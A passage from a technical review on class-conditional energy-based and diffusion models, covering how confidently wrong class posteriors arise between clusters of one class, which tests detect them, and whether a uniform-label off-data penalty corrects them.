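The floor also complicates comparisons between different numbers of classes, because the ceiling on the score rises from 17.32 for three classes to 20.50 for five and 21.74 for seven. In ten dimensions at mode scale 2.0, the CEBM's average rises from 17.32 to 19.38 and 20.13, but this is not evidence that the error grows, since the score for three classes was already at its ceiling.

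In five dimensions the average falls instead, from 17.32 for three classes to 15.13 for five and 9.05 for seven. The extra classes here all have several modes, and Park and Matsumoto explain that more of them share the posterior probability. If five classes had equally low ridges and each took one fifth of the probability, with the other two at the floor, the divergence would be only 7.1, even though the ridges could be just as bad as before.

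### Fewer stray samples, worse posteriors

Moving the modes of a class further apart has opposite effects on the two errors in the gap. Aithal and colleagues found far fewer interpolated samples between distant modes than between close ones, but the posterior at the midpoint generally gets worse with distance. In Park and Matsumoto's experiments, the CEBM's average midpoint KL increased with the mode scale for three, five and seven classes, in two, five and ten dimensions alike, except where it had already reached the ceiling.

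Samples depend on how much probability the model places in the gap, but the posterior depends only on the ratio of the class densities there, however small those densities are.

A simple calculation shows how the two errors separate. In the five-dimensional benchmark, the learned energy barrier between class 1's modes is about 21 per cent of the true one. For illustration, the calculation assumes that this share stays the same at every mode scale and that the model is exact for the other two classes.

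| Mode scale | True barrier | Learned barrier | Midpoint density relative to the peak | Midpoint KL without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 0.04 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 | 34.5 | 7.2 | 0.0007 | 17.0 |
| 2.0 | 61.8 | 13.0 | 0.000002 | 31.4 |

Doubling the mode scale raises the learned barrier, so fewer samples reach the middle. If the ridge is about as wide as the clusters, roughly 2 per cent of class 1's samples at mode scale 1.0 would fall within one standard deviation of the midpoint along the line, compared with about one in a million at mode scale 2.0. The missing part of the barrier, which determines the posterior, also grows from 12 units to 49. A user who inspected 10,000 samples at mode scale 2.0 would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one from the region where the model is most wrong about the class.

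The CEBM's measured averages in five dimensions were 9.4, 17.1 and 17.3. They rise in the same way, but the last two are at or near the ceiling, so they can't be used to confirm the size of the increase.

Closer modes also put more training data near the midpoint. In two dimensions at mode scale 1.0, about 25 of every 10,000 points of class 1 fall within 0.4 of the origin, so training somewhat corrects the energy there. At mode scale 2.0, almost none do. Part of the improvement at small separations therefore comes from this extra data.

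The evidence for the sampling half of the contrast is less consistent. When Ashiq and colleagues varied the spacing and width of the modes in their diffusion models, interpolation rates stayed roughly stable. A diffusion sampler can leave points in the gap between modes for reasons unrelated to the final energy barrier. No experiment here shows both trends in the same model, because neither Ashiq and colleagues nor Aithal and colleagues measured class posteriors, and Park and Matsumoto did not count stray samples in the grid above.

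Work on image classifiers shows why likelihood and class confidence need separate checks. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained class-conditional flows and tested them on blends of two images from different classes. For handwritten digits, the blends had much lower likelihoods than real images, and the model was less confident about their class. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the blends were slightly more likely than real images on average. All the blends passed a likelihood test that 21 per cent of real test images failed, and the model classified some of them with high confidence.

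Their blends run between two classes, while a mode bridge joins two clusters of one class, so this failure is related but not the same. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) repeated the test with a score-based model on 500 pairs of images and found that blends generally had lower likelihoods than the originals. That model therefore largely avoids the first problem, but an image can have a low likelihood under every class and still receive any posterior.

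The posterior is especially fragile for images because, as Fetaya and colleagues point out, the difference in log-likelihood needed for a confident classification is tiny compared with the log-likelihood of a whole image. With ten classes, a class that leads each of the others by 14 nats has a probability of 99.999 per cent. Their CIFAR-10 model gave a typical image a log-likelihood of about −7,500 nats, so an error of 0.2 per cent in one class's value is enough to turn an even posterior into near-certainty.

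## Which tests reveal the failure, and what does each miss?

Routine evaluation uses held-out data, which come from the same distribution as the training data and so have the same gaps. By direct calculation, only about one in 800 million class 1 points in the three-class example falls inside the dent at the origin. Held-out likelihood, accuracy and calibration error are all averages over held-out points, so a model with the dent passes. Accuracy is the weakest of the three tests because it depends only on which class gets the highest probability.

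A better estimate of calibration error does not reveal the failure. The usual estimator sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual frequency. Berta and colleagues replace the bins with a fitted function that corrects the model's probabilities, then measure how much the correction lowers the loss on held-out points. But the correction depends only on the prediction, so a midpoint with the output (0, 1, 0) gets the same correction as a genuine class 1 observation with that output. Suppose a tester adds 100 points at the origin, with labels drawn evenly from the three classes, to 10,000 ordinary test points. The average calibration error for class 1 would still be below 1 per cent, although the model is badly wrong at all 100 added points.

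Tests based on the score miss the same errors that the score misses. A kernel Stein discrepancy uses only the model's score to measure how well a sample fits the model, so it doesn't need the normalising constant. If the kernel, a measure of similarity between points, never exceeds 1, the discrepancy is at most the average size of the score error over the data. For the dent, that average is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. In *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood*, Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022) derive a similar upper bound on kernel Stein discrepancies for discrete data, in terms of a version of the Fisher divergence.

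### Querying the posterior in the gap

The direct test is to evaluate the model in the gap between modes and compare its posterior with the exact one. This requires known densities or a symmetry that determines the exact posterior. For the midpoint query, a tester averages the centres of two modes of one class, computes every class's energy at that point at the lowest noise level, and applies the softmax.

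The query takes little compute, but testing only one symmetric point can mislead. A model that outputs one third for every class throughout the gap gets a perfect score at the origin. At a = 0.2 on the line between class 1's modes, where the exact probability of class 1 is 0.97, the same output has a KL divergence of 0.96.

A sweep covers the whole line. The tester evaluates the model at

y(t) = (1 − t) m₁ + t m₂

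for t from 0 to 1, where m₁ and m₂ are the centres of the two modes. Park and Matsumoto plotted the energies of all classes along such a line as well as the posterior. This makes the cause of the error easier to find, because a low ridge in one class and a steep rise in the others can produce the same probabilities.

The steps must be small. With ten evenly spaced points, including both centres, the two nearest the midpoint are at a = ±0.22, where the exact probability of class 1 is already 0.985. A model that is certain of class 1 along the entire line would look almost perfect at all ten. This model's error in the probability of class 1 is 0.67 at the midpoint but averages only 0.03 along the line, so the worst point is more informative than the mean.

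A grid also covers points off the line, such as (1, 0), where class 0 should get two thirds of the probability. With a spacing of 0.05, a 6 by 6 square needs 14,641 points. The same spacing in five dimensions needs 26 billion, so a tester has to use planes through several modes instead, or random points, most of which land far from any line of interest.

Combining observations makes small errors easier to detect. Park and Matsumoto tested classes that each generate three independent two-dimensional observations. The observations' energies add up, and so do the errors in those energies. With every observation at its midpoint, the correct probability is still one third for each class. For their model without the off-data penalty, the average KL divergence rose from 10.3 with one observation to 13.2 with two and 14.6 with three. On 100 ordinary queries, the average was about 10⁻⁷.

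The probability floor described earlier hides most of that growth. Two of the four runs with three observations scored exactly 17.322. If class 1 led in every run, a score of 10.3 for one observation would imply roughly 33 for three. Reporting logits, the negative energies plus the log priors, avoids the problem. Subtracting the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits from each logit gives the log probabilities without taking the logarithm of zero.

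Every posterior test also needs several training runs. If one run in four fails, there is a 32 per cent chance that none of four runs will show the failure, and it takes 11 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Park and Matsumoto used two to four runs. They recommend tuning their penalty on held-out points in the gap, which is sensible if the right answers there are known, but the final test then needs different points.

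### Counting misplaced samples

The simplest density test is to generate many samples and count those more than six standard deviations from every mode. For a conditional model, the test should use only the requested class's modes, since otherwise a sample generated for class 0 that lands in class 2's cluster counts as valid.

The threshold of six standard deviations doesn't work in high dimensions. A genuine sample lies farther than that from its own centre about twice in a billion draws in one dimension and about once in a million in five. In 100 dimensions the typical distance is ten standard deviations, so the threshold would reject nearly every genuine sample. A tester can instead set the threshold so that it rejects a fixed, tiny share of genuine samples.

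Finding no stray samples only puts an upper limit on their rate. After 10,000 clean samples, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The number of stray samples found also depends on the sampler, as the comparison of DDIM and DDPM showed. Counting them is almost useless for checking the posterior, because samples almost never land in a dent like the one at the origin.

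For images, an exact rule can replace the distance. Bhosale and colleagues built two sets of pictures to do this. One shows four playing cards in a square, and a program checks that the number, colour and type of symbols fit each card's value. The other shows chessboards, and a program matches each piece to a template, reconstructs the position and uses a chess library to check whether it is legal. Checking 100 images takes about 2.5 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for people looking for malformed hands.

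These checkers accept every real image but may still misread generated ones. A smudged bishop might match the template for a pawn, for example, and the checker would then count an invalid board as legal. For handwritten digits, Bhosale and colleagues flag any image that a classifier labels with less than 98 per cent confidence. This is a poor test here because a classifier can be very confident far from its training data.

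Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In pictures of shapes, Aithal and colleagues counted only repeated shapes, while Bhosale and colleagues also counted missing and misplaced ones, so their error rates are not comparable.

A model that copies its training images would break no rules, so Bhosale and colleagues separately count the legal boards that match a training board. They had no rules like these for ImageNet photographs, so they measured how many generated images lie close to real ones in another network's feature space. They describe reliable detection in natural images as an open problem. A photograph that lies between modes is not necessarily an error, since some interpolation is desirable.

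Neither kind of count detects a missing mode or wrong proportions. To detect these, a tester can train the model on a mixture with known weights, assign each generated sample to its nearest mode, and compare each mode's share of the samples with its weight. The weights should be unequal, because a sampler that starts symmetrically between two modes can produce equal shares regardless of what the model has learned. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of a true share of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.005.

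### Long chains and aligned energies

Correct shares among the samples don't guarantee correct energies at the lowest noise level, which the class posterior uses. Zhang, Tan and Ou (2023), in *Persistently trained, diffusion-assisted energy-based models*, propose three criteria for the energy itself:

- Long sampling chains that start from real data remain realistic.
- Chains that start from random noise become realistic.
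- The energies of separate modes have the right heights relative to each other.

Zhang, Tan and Ou show with a small example that the first criterion does not imply the third. They trained an energy model on 750 points around −2 and 250 around 2, both with standard deviation 0.1. Training used persistent chains, which continue from earlier samples instead of restarting. Long chains started from the data kept the 3:1 ratio, which looks like success, but chains started from noise reached both modes in the wrong proportions.

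The learned energy was much higher at −2, where most of the data lie, than at 2. It was higher even than at 1, where there are no data. In other training runs, the order of the two modes could reverse. The chains started from real data looked right only because, as in Kim and Ye's test, they never left the mode where they started.

The criteria also come apart across training methods. The table gives their summary for four ways of starting the chains during training.

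| Chains in training start from | Stable from data | Realistic from noise | Energies aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier samples | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | No | No | No |
| Random noise | No | Yes | No |
| Earlier samples, sometimes noise | No | Yes | No |

A tester can check the alignment without running chains. If two clusters have the same shape, the energy difference between their centres should equal the log of the ratio of their shares. In the example, the energy at −2 should be log 3, or 1.1 units, lower than at 2. Clusters of different shapes need a correction for their volumes. The check works on real data if the clusters are distinct enough to count the points in each, but it misses errors in the gap between them, such as the dent at the origin, which doesn't change the energy at either centre of class 1.

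For images, where the true energies are unknown, Zhang, Tan and Ou tested whether the learned density separates pictures of clothing from digits and letters. A good score on this test is weak evidence of alignment, because persistent training scored between 0.83 and 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing, despite its misaligned energies in the small example. Zhang, Tan and Ou's own method scored between 0.93 and 0.98, which they take as a sign of better alignment.

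### Detection without a known distribution

Most users can't compare a sample with the true density. Aithal and colleagues proposed a test that uses only the generation process. At each step, a diffusion model's score gives a prediction of the final clean sample. For a noisy sample y at noise level σ, the prediction is

ŷ = y + σ² × score

apart from a rescaling in some models. The test records this prediction over a window of n steps and computes its variance:

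V = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average prediction over the window. For a sample inside a mode, the prediction settles early. Between modes the score is steep, so a small movement of the sample can shift the prediction from one mode towards the other. Samples with a variance above a chosen threshold are then discarded.

| Data | Window | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
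| Gaussians on a line | Last 15 steps | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of Gaussians | Last 20 steps | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | Steps 850 to 700 of 1,000, counting down | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | Not stated | 80% | 81% |

The hand result comes from about 130 images that Aithal and colleagues labelled themselves, only 40 of which had missing or extra fingers. With so few, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 65 to 90 per cent. In this sample, the filter would lower the share of malformed hands from 31 to about 10 per cent.

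The filter is more useful when errors are common. If 5 per cent of shape pictures are invalid, filtering reduces that to about 0.3 per cent, and half of the discarded pictures are valid. Bhosale and colleagues found only 52 stray samples per million on a line. At that frequency, a filter with the rates in the first row would discard 20,000 valid samples per million to remove 49 stray ones.

The window is also hard to choose, because it differs between datasets and a user without labelled errors has no obvious way to find it. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) retested the method on 128 generated hands, using a different diffusion model, a deterministic sampler and independent annotators. The variance separated good hands from bad ones well, but they had picked the window that gave the best result. The replication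 is therefore better evidence that the variance is related to errors than that the method works as a ready-made detector.

Sobieski and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the variance. The first slightly perturbs the starting noise 32 times, generates an image from each version and measures the spread. It did slightly better than the variance but required many extra runs. The second estimates the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the model can vary the image. The estimate was higher for malformed hands and did better than both other measures, but its performance depended strongly on the noise level, which they also chose for the best result.

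One attempt to extend the test to conditional generation failed. Wichitwechkarn, Fox and Choudhary (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models*, studied models that fill in missing values in time series. They built datasets with an exact relation between variables, such as a third variable equal to the difference of the first two, and measured how far each answer deviated from it. Three versions of the trajectory measure, covering the given values, the filled-in values or both, did not track this error.

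A different measure did detect the error. It adds a little noise to the completed series, removes it in a single step and measures how much the series changes. The adapted measures' failure doesn't refute Aithal and colleagues, because a broken relation is not the same as a point between modes, and the adapted measures used the entire process instead of a late window. But it shows that the test can't simply be transferred to a conditional model.

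Other papers have reused the idea without settling how reliable it is. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) uses the variance for video diffusion. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) proposes related signals for models that predict the next frame of an environment, including how far the clean prediction moves between late steps and how much predictions differ across noise seeds. It also reports that errors concentrate where the training data are sparse.

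The formula suggests that the filter can miss some errors. If a deterministic sampler leaves a sample stuck exactly halfway between two equal modes, the sample's predicted clean version is the midpoint at every step. The variance of these predictions is zero, so the filter would keep the sample, and it could also keep samples close to the midpoint.

A query to a class posterior has no generation history. Aithal and colleagues describe a variant that adds several levels of noise to a finished sample and compares the resulting predictions, and a user could apply it to any observation. The variant might mark the observation as unusual, but it would not give the correct class probabilities.

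Comparing models trained from different seeds checks the posterior more directly, but the models can agree and still be wrong. In Park and Matsumoto's main test, this comparison would have revealed the mixture density network's failure, because its runs disagreed, but not the energy-based model's, because every run gave the same wrong answer.

### A protocol for real data

When the true distribution is unknown, a combination of these tests can still find many failures:

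1. Cluster the training data within each class, and record the centre, spread and share of every cluster.
2. Sweep the line between each pair of clusters in the same class, in steps much smaller than the clusters, and add random points around it. Record the logits of all classes, and flag confident answers at points much farther from the training data than held-out observations are.
3. Repeat the sweep with about ten training seeds and at least one different type of model. Treat disagreement as a warning, but do not treat agreement as a pass.
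4. Generate samples with two samplers, count those outside all clusters of their class, and compare the share in each cluster with the data. Compare the energies at the cluster centres as well.
5. Fit a simple mixture to the real data, draw an artificial training set of the same size from it, and train the same model on that. The exact posterior is now known, so all the tests with known answers apply.

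The fifth step is the closest substitute for ground truth. If the model is confidently wrong between the artificial clusters, it probably can't be trusted between the real ones. Success is less informative, because real clusters may have heavier tails, curved shapes or connections that the fitted mixture lacks.

No such protocol can establish the correct class probabilities in a real gap, because they depend on unobserved tails and on how often foreign observations arrive. Such a protocol also cannot show that the gap is empty, since the training set may have missed a rare group of patients there. Settling either question requires new labelled observations from the gap or knowledge of the process that generates them.

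## Does training a model to be uncertain away from the data work?

A developer who has no labelled observations from the gap can train the model on made-up ones. Park and Matsumoto's off-data penalty, which they call valley regularisation, trains the model on random points labelled "all classes equally likely". In their tests, it removes most of the false certainty at the midpoint in two dimensions, with mixed results in five and ten. It also makes the model uncertain at many nearby points where the exact posterior is confident.

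### The penalty step by step

Each training step adds four operations to the usual ones:

1. Take the range of the training data in every coordinate and stretch it to 1.5 times its width, which gives a box around the data.
2. Draw random points uniformly from this box, without checking whether they fall near a cluster.
3. Compute every class's energy at each point, at the lowest noise level, and turn the energies into a posterior with the softmax.
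4. Add to the loss the cross-entropy between a uniform label and this posterior, multiplied by a weight w.

For K classes, the penalty at a point y is

V(y) = −(1/K) Σ log P(k | y)

This equals log K plus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's posterior. Its minimum is log K, or 1.10 for three classes, when the model gives each class a probability of one third. A posterior of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) gives a value of 3.08.

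The true posterior at the midpoint is uniform, so the KL there is V minus log K. Park and Matsumoto's main test therefore measures the training penalty itself at a single point.

### Earlier versions for classifiers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used the same penalty to make classifiers less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The choice of training points mattered a great deal. In a two-dimensional example with two classes, each a Gaussian cluster, the classifier remained over-confident near the clusters when they drew 100 points from a square 100 units wide. When they drew 100 points from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only at the clusters, even when tested on the larger square.

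Their image experiments were just as sensitive. A classifier for house numbers, trained to be uncertain on CIFAR-10 pictures, detected practically all images from three other sources, up from about half. When they swapped the two datasets, the CIFAR-10 classifier detected 99.8 per cent of house numbers, but its detection of unfamiliar photographs fell from 14 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Hein and colleagues proved that some correction is needed far from the data. A network of piecewise linear units divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. A ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes linearly with distance. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by an amount that grows linearly with distance, so the probability of its class tends to 1. This holds in almost every direction, as long as no two classes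 have identical slopes in any region.

The theorem concerns points far outside the data, so it does not explain the mode-bridge artifact at the midpoint between clusters. It also doesn't apply to Park and Matsumoto's network, which takes the class as an input instead of having one output per class. Far out along almost any ray, the class vector only shifts the energy by a constant, so the energy has the same slope for every class and the differences between classes level off.

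Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised confidence on them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this lowered the average confidence on such noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum with ten classes. But when they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the most confident point, the average rose to 0.985. A second version ran this search during training and penalised confidence at that point instead, which lowered the average to 0.11. Neither version made the classifier less confident on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. Multiplying a noise image by a large enough number also still produced 99.9 per cent confidence, although the typical factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

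Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the noise with a large, varied collection of real images. At a threshold that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar images, their CIFAR-10 classifier raised false alarms on 9.5 per cent of familiar ones, down from 34.9 per cent. Outliers made by adding noise to training images did not help, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern. They used a weight of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which they chose using different outliers from those in the final test. They suggested replacing the uniform label with the class frequencies when some classes are more common than others.

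Training on real outliers still leaves regions away from the data where the model is confident. Meinke and Hein started from 200 noise images and searched near each one for a point where the classifier was confident. On all five datasets they tried, they found a point near every noise image where the classifier trained with Outlier Exposure was more confident than on a typical test image. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that a collection of outliers may not match the task, and that accommodating many kinds of outlier can reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

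### Results at the midpoint

In the main five-dimensional test, with a penalty weight of 1.5, Park and Matsumoto's four runs had midpoint KLs of 0.003, 0.042, 0.030 and 0.156. The mean was 0.058 (standard deviation 0.067), compared with 17.32 in every run without the penalty. If the other two classes split the remaining probability equally, the worst run gives class 1 a probability of about 0.61, which is too high but far from certain. Their reported 300-fold improvement is less meaningful, because the probability floor limits the baseline's score.

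They had first used a weight of 1.0. Three of the four runs then scored about 0.04, but the fourth scored 0.97 and gave class 1 a probability of 0.90, so they raised the weight to 1.5 and measured the same point again. A weight of 2.0 lowered the fourth run's score only from 0.16 to 0.13 and doubled the error on the data. Because they adjusted the weight after seeing results at the test point, the mean of 0.058 is partly a result of that tuning, and fresh runs might do worse.

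The small remaining errors add up when a query combines several observations. In the test with three independent two-dimensional observations, the average midpoint KL was 0.014 for one observation, 0.059 for two and 0.132 for three. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error in the logits, so doubling and tripling that error should give 0.056 and 0.126, close to the measured values. The posteriors were still far better than those of separate classifiers trained for each combination of observations, whose KL averaged 0.70 with all three.

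Park and Matsumoto also varied the number of dimensions, the separation of the modes and the number of classes. The table gives the mean midpoint KL with the penalty, over two or three runs per setting.

| Dimensions | Classes | Mode scale 1.0 | Mode scale 1.5 | Mode scale 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.74 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
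| 5 | 5 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.29 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 7 | 5.62 | 1.12 | 0.29 |

The penalty lowers the mean score in all 27 settings, by factors from 1.3 to 771, but the resulting posterior is not always usable. In ten dimensions with three classes, scores of 3.3 to 4.8 correspond to a probability of at least 99.7 per cent for class 1, if it leads the other two equally, so the improvement would make little difference to someone relying on that posterior.

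The largest improvement is in the setting where they tuned the weight. With the number of dimensions, the weight and the three classes unchanged, the mean is close to 2 at the two smaller separations. At mode scale 1.5, one run scored 3.96 and the other 0.004, so their average is weak evidence of what a third run would score.

### What the combined loss rewards

Meinke and Hein show that this kind of penalty follows from their background model. Treating the classifier's output as the full posterior and dropping the density terms reduces maximum likelihood to the classification loss plus the uniform-label penalty. The weight w then replaces λ, the prior odds of background against data.

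This makes it possible to calculate what a perfectly flexible model would learn. Suppose the classification loss has a weight of 1 and score matching does not interfere. The sum of the two losses is then smallest when

P(k | y) = [p(y) P*(k | y) + (w/K) u(y)] / [p(y) + w u(y)]

where p is the density of the data, P* is the exact posterior and u is the density of the random points. Park and Matsumoto's figures imply a box about 10.6 units wide in each coordinate.

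In two dimensions, with their weight of 0.3, this formula gives an average KL divergence of 0.035 on the data at mode scale 2.0. They measured an increase from 0.000 to 0.044. In five dimensions, with a weight of 1.5, the formula gives about 0.003, and they measured between 0.001 and 0.002. The divergence on the data therefore looks like a consequence of the loss, and better optimisation would not remove it. It comes mainly from real observations at the edges of the clusters, where the data density is low enough for the random points to have an effect. The divergence also rises with the number of classes, and reached 0.033 with seven classes in five dimensions.

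The same formula shows how far the uncertainty spreads. On the line between class 1's modes in the two-dimensional example, the ideal model gives class 1 a probability of one half at a = 1.09, more than halfway from the midpoint to the mode, while the exact posterior passes one half at a = 0.053. At a = 0.5, the exact probability of class 1 is 99.999 per cent, but the ideal model assigns it one third.

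| Model | Error at the midpoint | Average error along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of class 1 everywhere | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Ideal model with a weight of 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| One third for every class everywhere | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The errors in the table are absolute differences from the exact probability of class 1. By this measure, the penalty replaces a severe error in a narrow region with an equally large one over about half of the line.

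Someone who believes in a background of foreign observations can defend the trade-off, but only if the weight matches the odds they would give that an observation comes from the background. A weight of 0.3 corresponds to a belief that 23 per cent of all observations do, and a weight of 55, which Park and Matsumoto use in eleven dimensions, corresponds to 98 per cent. They chose these weights because they worked at the midpoint, not because they expected so many foreign observations.

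Work on images shows the same drawback in practice. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Outlier Exposure, then tested it on pictures whose appearance had changed but whose correct label had not. A noisy photograph of a cat, for example, lies outside the training distribution but should still be labeled a cat. The classifier's accuracy on these pictures was more than 10 percentage points lower than an ordinary classifier's.

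A uniform label discards information about which classes an input resembles. A school bus, for instance, is not a truck, but it looks more like a truck than a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, call this loss over-softening. They replace the uniform label with the model's own prediction, which they flatten by dividing its logits by a learned number, the temperature. This keeps the classes in the same order. Compared with Outlier Exposure, their method lowered the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 9.1 percentage points.

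Their method would suit the mode-bridge artifact poorly, because there the model's own prediction is the problem. If class 1 leads the others by 80 and 128 energy units, its probability is still 99.97 per cent at a temperature of 10.

### Why does the required weight grow?

Park and Matsumoto had to raise the weight steeply with the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | 2 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 and 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
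|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 55 |

They explain this by the energy gap between classes at the midpoint, which grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A larger gap pushes the softmax exponentially closer to certainty. They argue that the penalty's gradient vanishes as the softmax saturates, so the penalty's weight has to grow exponentially to compensate. They add that the weight must stay small in two to four dimensions, because random points there often land in real clusters.

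The claim about the gradient is wrong for the penalty they define. The derivative of V with respect to the logit of class k is

∂V/∂(logit k) = P(k | y) − 1/K

For the posterior (0, 1, 0), this gives (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), the largest gradient possible with three classes. Gradient descent moves the posterior toward uniform, and the gradient vanishes only when the posterior is uniform.

A theorem by Wan and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. When the label is uniform, one gradient step on the logits shrinks the gap between the two leading classes by the step size times the difference between their probabilities. That difference is almost 1 for a confident prediction, so the gap closes at a nearly constant rate. Closing a gap of 80 units would therefore take about twice as many steps as closing one of 40 units, not e⁴⁰ times as many.

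Park and Matsumoto's explanation would fit a different penalty. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, reward high entropy, which amounts to reversing the direction of the KL divergence. The derivative of the entropy H is

∂H/∂(logit k) = P(k) × (−log P(k) − H)

The factor P(k) makes this gradient nearly zero for classes with almost no probability. If class 1 leads both other classes by 10 units, the gradient on each of the other two logits is about 0.0005, compared with one third under Park and Matsumoto's penalty.

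Their explanation could also be right simply because of how the training code is written. If that code applies the same probability floor that the evaluation code seems to use, classes below the floor contribute no gradient, so the penalty stops working where the model is most confident.

Minimizing the combined loss shouldn't require a larger weight either. In ten dimensions, even with a weight of 0.3, the weighted density of random points at the midpoint is about 10⁴³ times the density of the data, so the ideal model would be uniform there. The difficulty must come from training, which uses a limited number of points and fits one network to several losses at once.

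One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is that random points rarely land near the midpoint when there are many dimensions. A cube around the midpoint, one quarter as wide as the box, contains about 1 in 16 of the points in two dimensions, 1 in 1,024 in five and one in a million in ten. Of ten million training points, about 625,000 would land there in two dimensions and about ten in ten dimensions. A higher weight increases each point's effect, but it can't correct a region that no point reaches.

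The published weights neither confirm nor rule this out. If the weight had to make up for the falling share of points in this cube, it would need to rise 65,536-fold from two to ten dimensions, but it rose only 83-fold. A cube 58 per cent as wide as the box would match the actual rise, but that width is chosen to fit the data, so the match doesn't test the explanation. Sampling volume also doesn't explain why, in ten dimensions at mode scale 2.0, the penalty works with five or seven classes but not with three, because the share of points near the midpoint is the same in each case. Softmax saturation doesn't explain the difference either, because the energy gaps in the true distribution don't depend on the number of classes.

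A direct test would be to shrink the box while keeping the weight and the number of random points fixed. This should hardly change the results if vanishing gradients are the cause, but should improve them if the points are too sparse. In the two-dimensional example by Lee and colleagues, which is a small version of this test, the smaller square did fix the over-confidence.

### A flat posterior does not correct the density

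The penalty depends only on differences between the classes' energies at the same point. In the three-class example, lowering all three energies by the same amount near the origin fills the gap with spurious samples but leaves the penalty unchanged.

The model can therefore reach a uniform posterior at the midpoint by raising the energy of class 1, lowering the energies of the other classes, or both. If the three energies could move independently, their sum would stay constant, because the components of the gradient add up to zero. If class 1 started 80 units below one class and 128 below the other, reaching a uniform posterior would raise class 1 by 69 units and lower the other two by 11 and 59. The penalty would weaken the bridge in class 1 but make the midpoint more probable under both other classes, relative to their modes.

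In a real network the energies share weights and can't change independently, so the actual changes could be quite different. Park and Matsumoto report the posterior with and without the penalty, but not the individual energies after the correction. They also compared samples from their model with the true distribution. The KL divergence between the histograms was 0.060, against 0.133 for a standard smoothing method. They did not include the model without the penalty in this comparison, so it does not show whether the penalty improved or worsened the samples.

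### Choosing points and labels for the gap

If random points rarely reach the gap, an obvious fix is to place points there. The coverage problem predates neural classifiers of this kind. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) warns that an "exorbitant" number of uniform artificial outliers may be needed when they cover a much larger region than the data.

Lee and colleagues trained a generator together with the classifier to produce points just outside the data. This raised the detection rate for unfamiliar photographs from 14.0 to 39.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. But *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) found that the generated points covered only part of the boundary around the data, even in two dimensions and after much tuning. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) used a different generator,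 whose points covered the boundary better.

Later methods often work with a network's internal features, which have fewer dimensions than the raw input. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2021) samples features except in a two-dimensional demonstration, where it draws uniform points from the raw space. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another approach, which estimates a distribution of features for each class and draws outliers from its low-likelihood region.

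All of these methods aim at the outer edge of the data or of a class. The mode-bridge artifact lies in a more specific place, so a simpler procedure may be enough. A developer could cluster the training data within each class, pick two clusters of the same class, choose a random point on the line between their centres and add some noise. Nearly every point would land in or near the suspect region, in any number of dimensions. The search that Hein and colleagues run from each random point could also help by moving the points towards places where the model is over-confident, but in low dimensions it could move them into a real cluster, where confidence is correct. Neither procedure has been tried on this problem.

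The choice of label matters more with better placement, because uniform labels concentrated on that line would mostly flatten answers that were already correct under the exact posterior. A developer could fit a simple mixture to the data, possibly with an explicit background component, and use its posterior as the label. The network would then learn the mixture's assumptions about the tails, and using the mixture directly for such queries might work better.

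Park and Matsumoto recommend choosing the weight on a small set of held-out points in the gap, training with several seeds and keeping the best-calibrated run. The choice of points largely determines the outcome. If every held-out point is a midpoint with a uniform label, the procedure favours ever larger weights until the cost on the data becomes visible. A more balanced set for the three-class example would include the following points:

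| Point | Exact posterior | KL of a uniform answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.00) | 0.46 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | (0.01, 0.97, 0.01) | 0.96 |
| (1, −1) | (0.00, 1.00, 0.00) | 1.10 |

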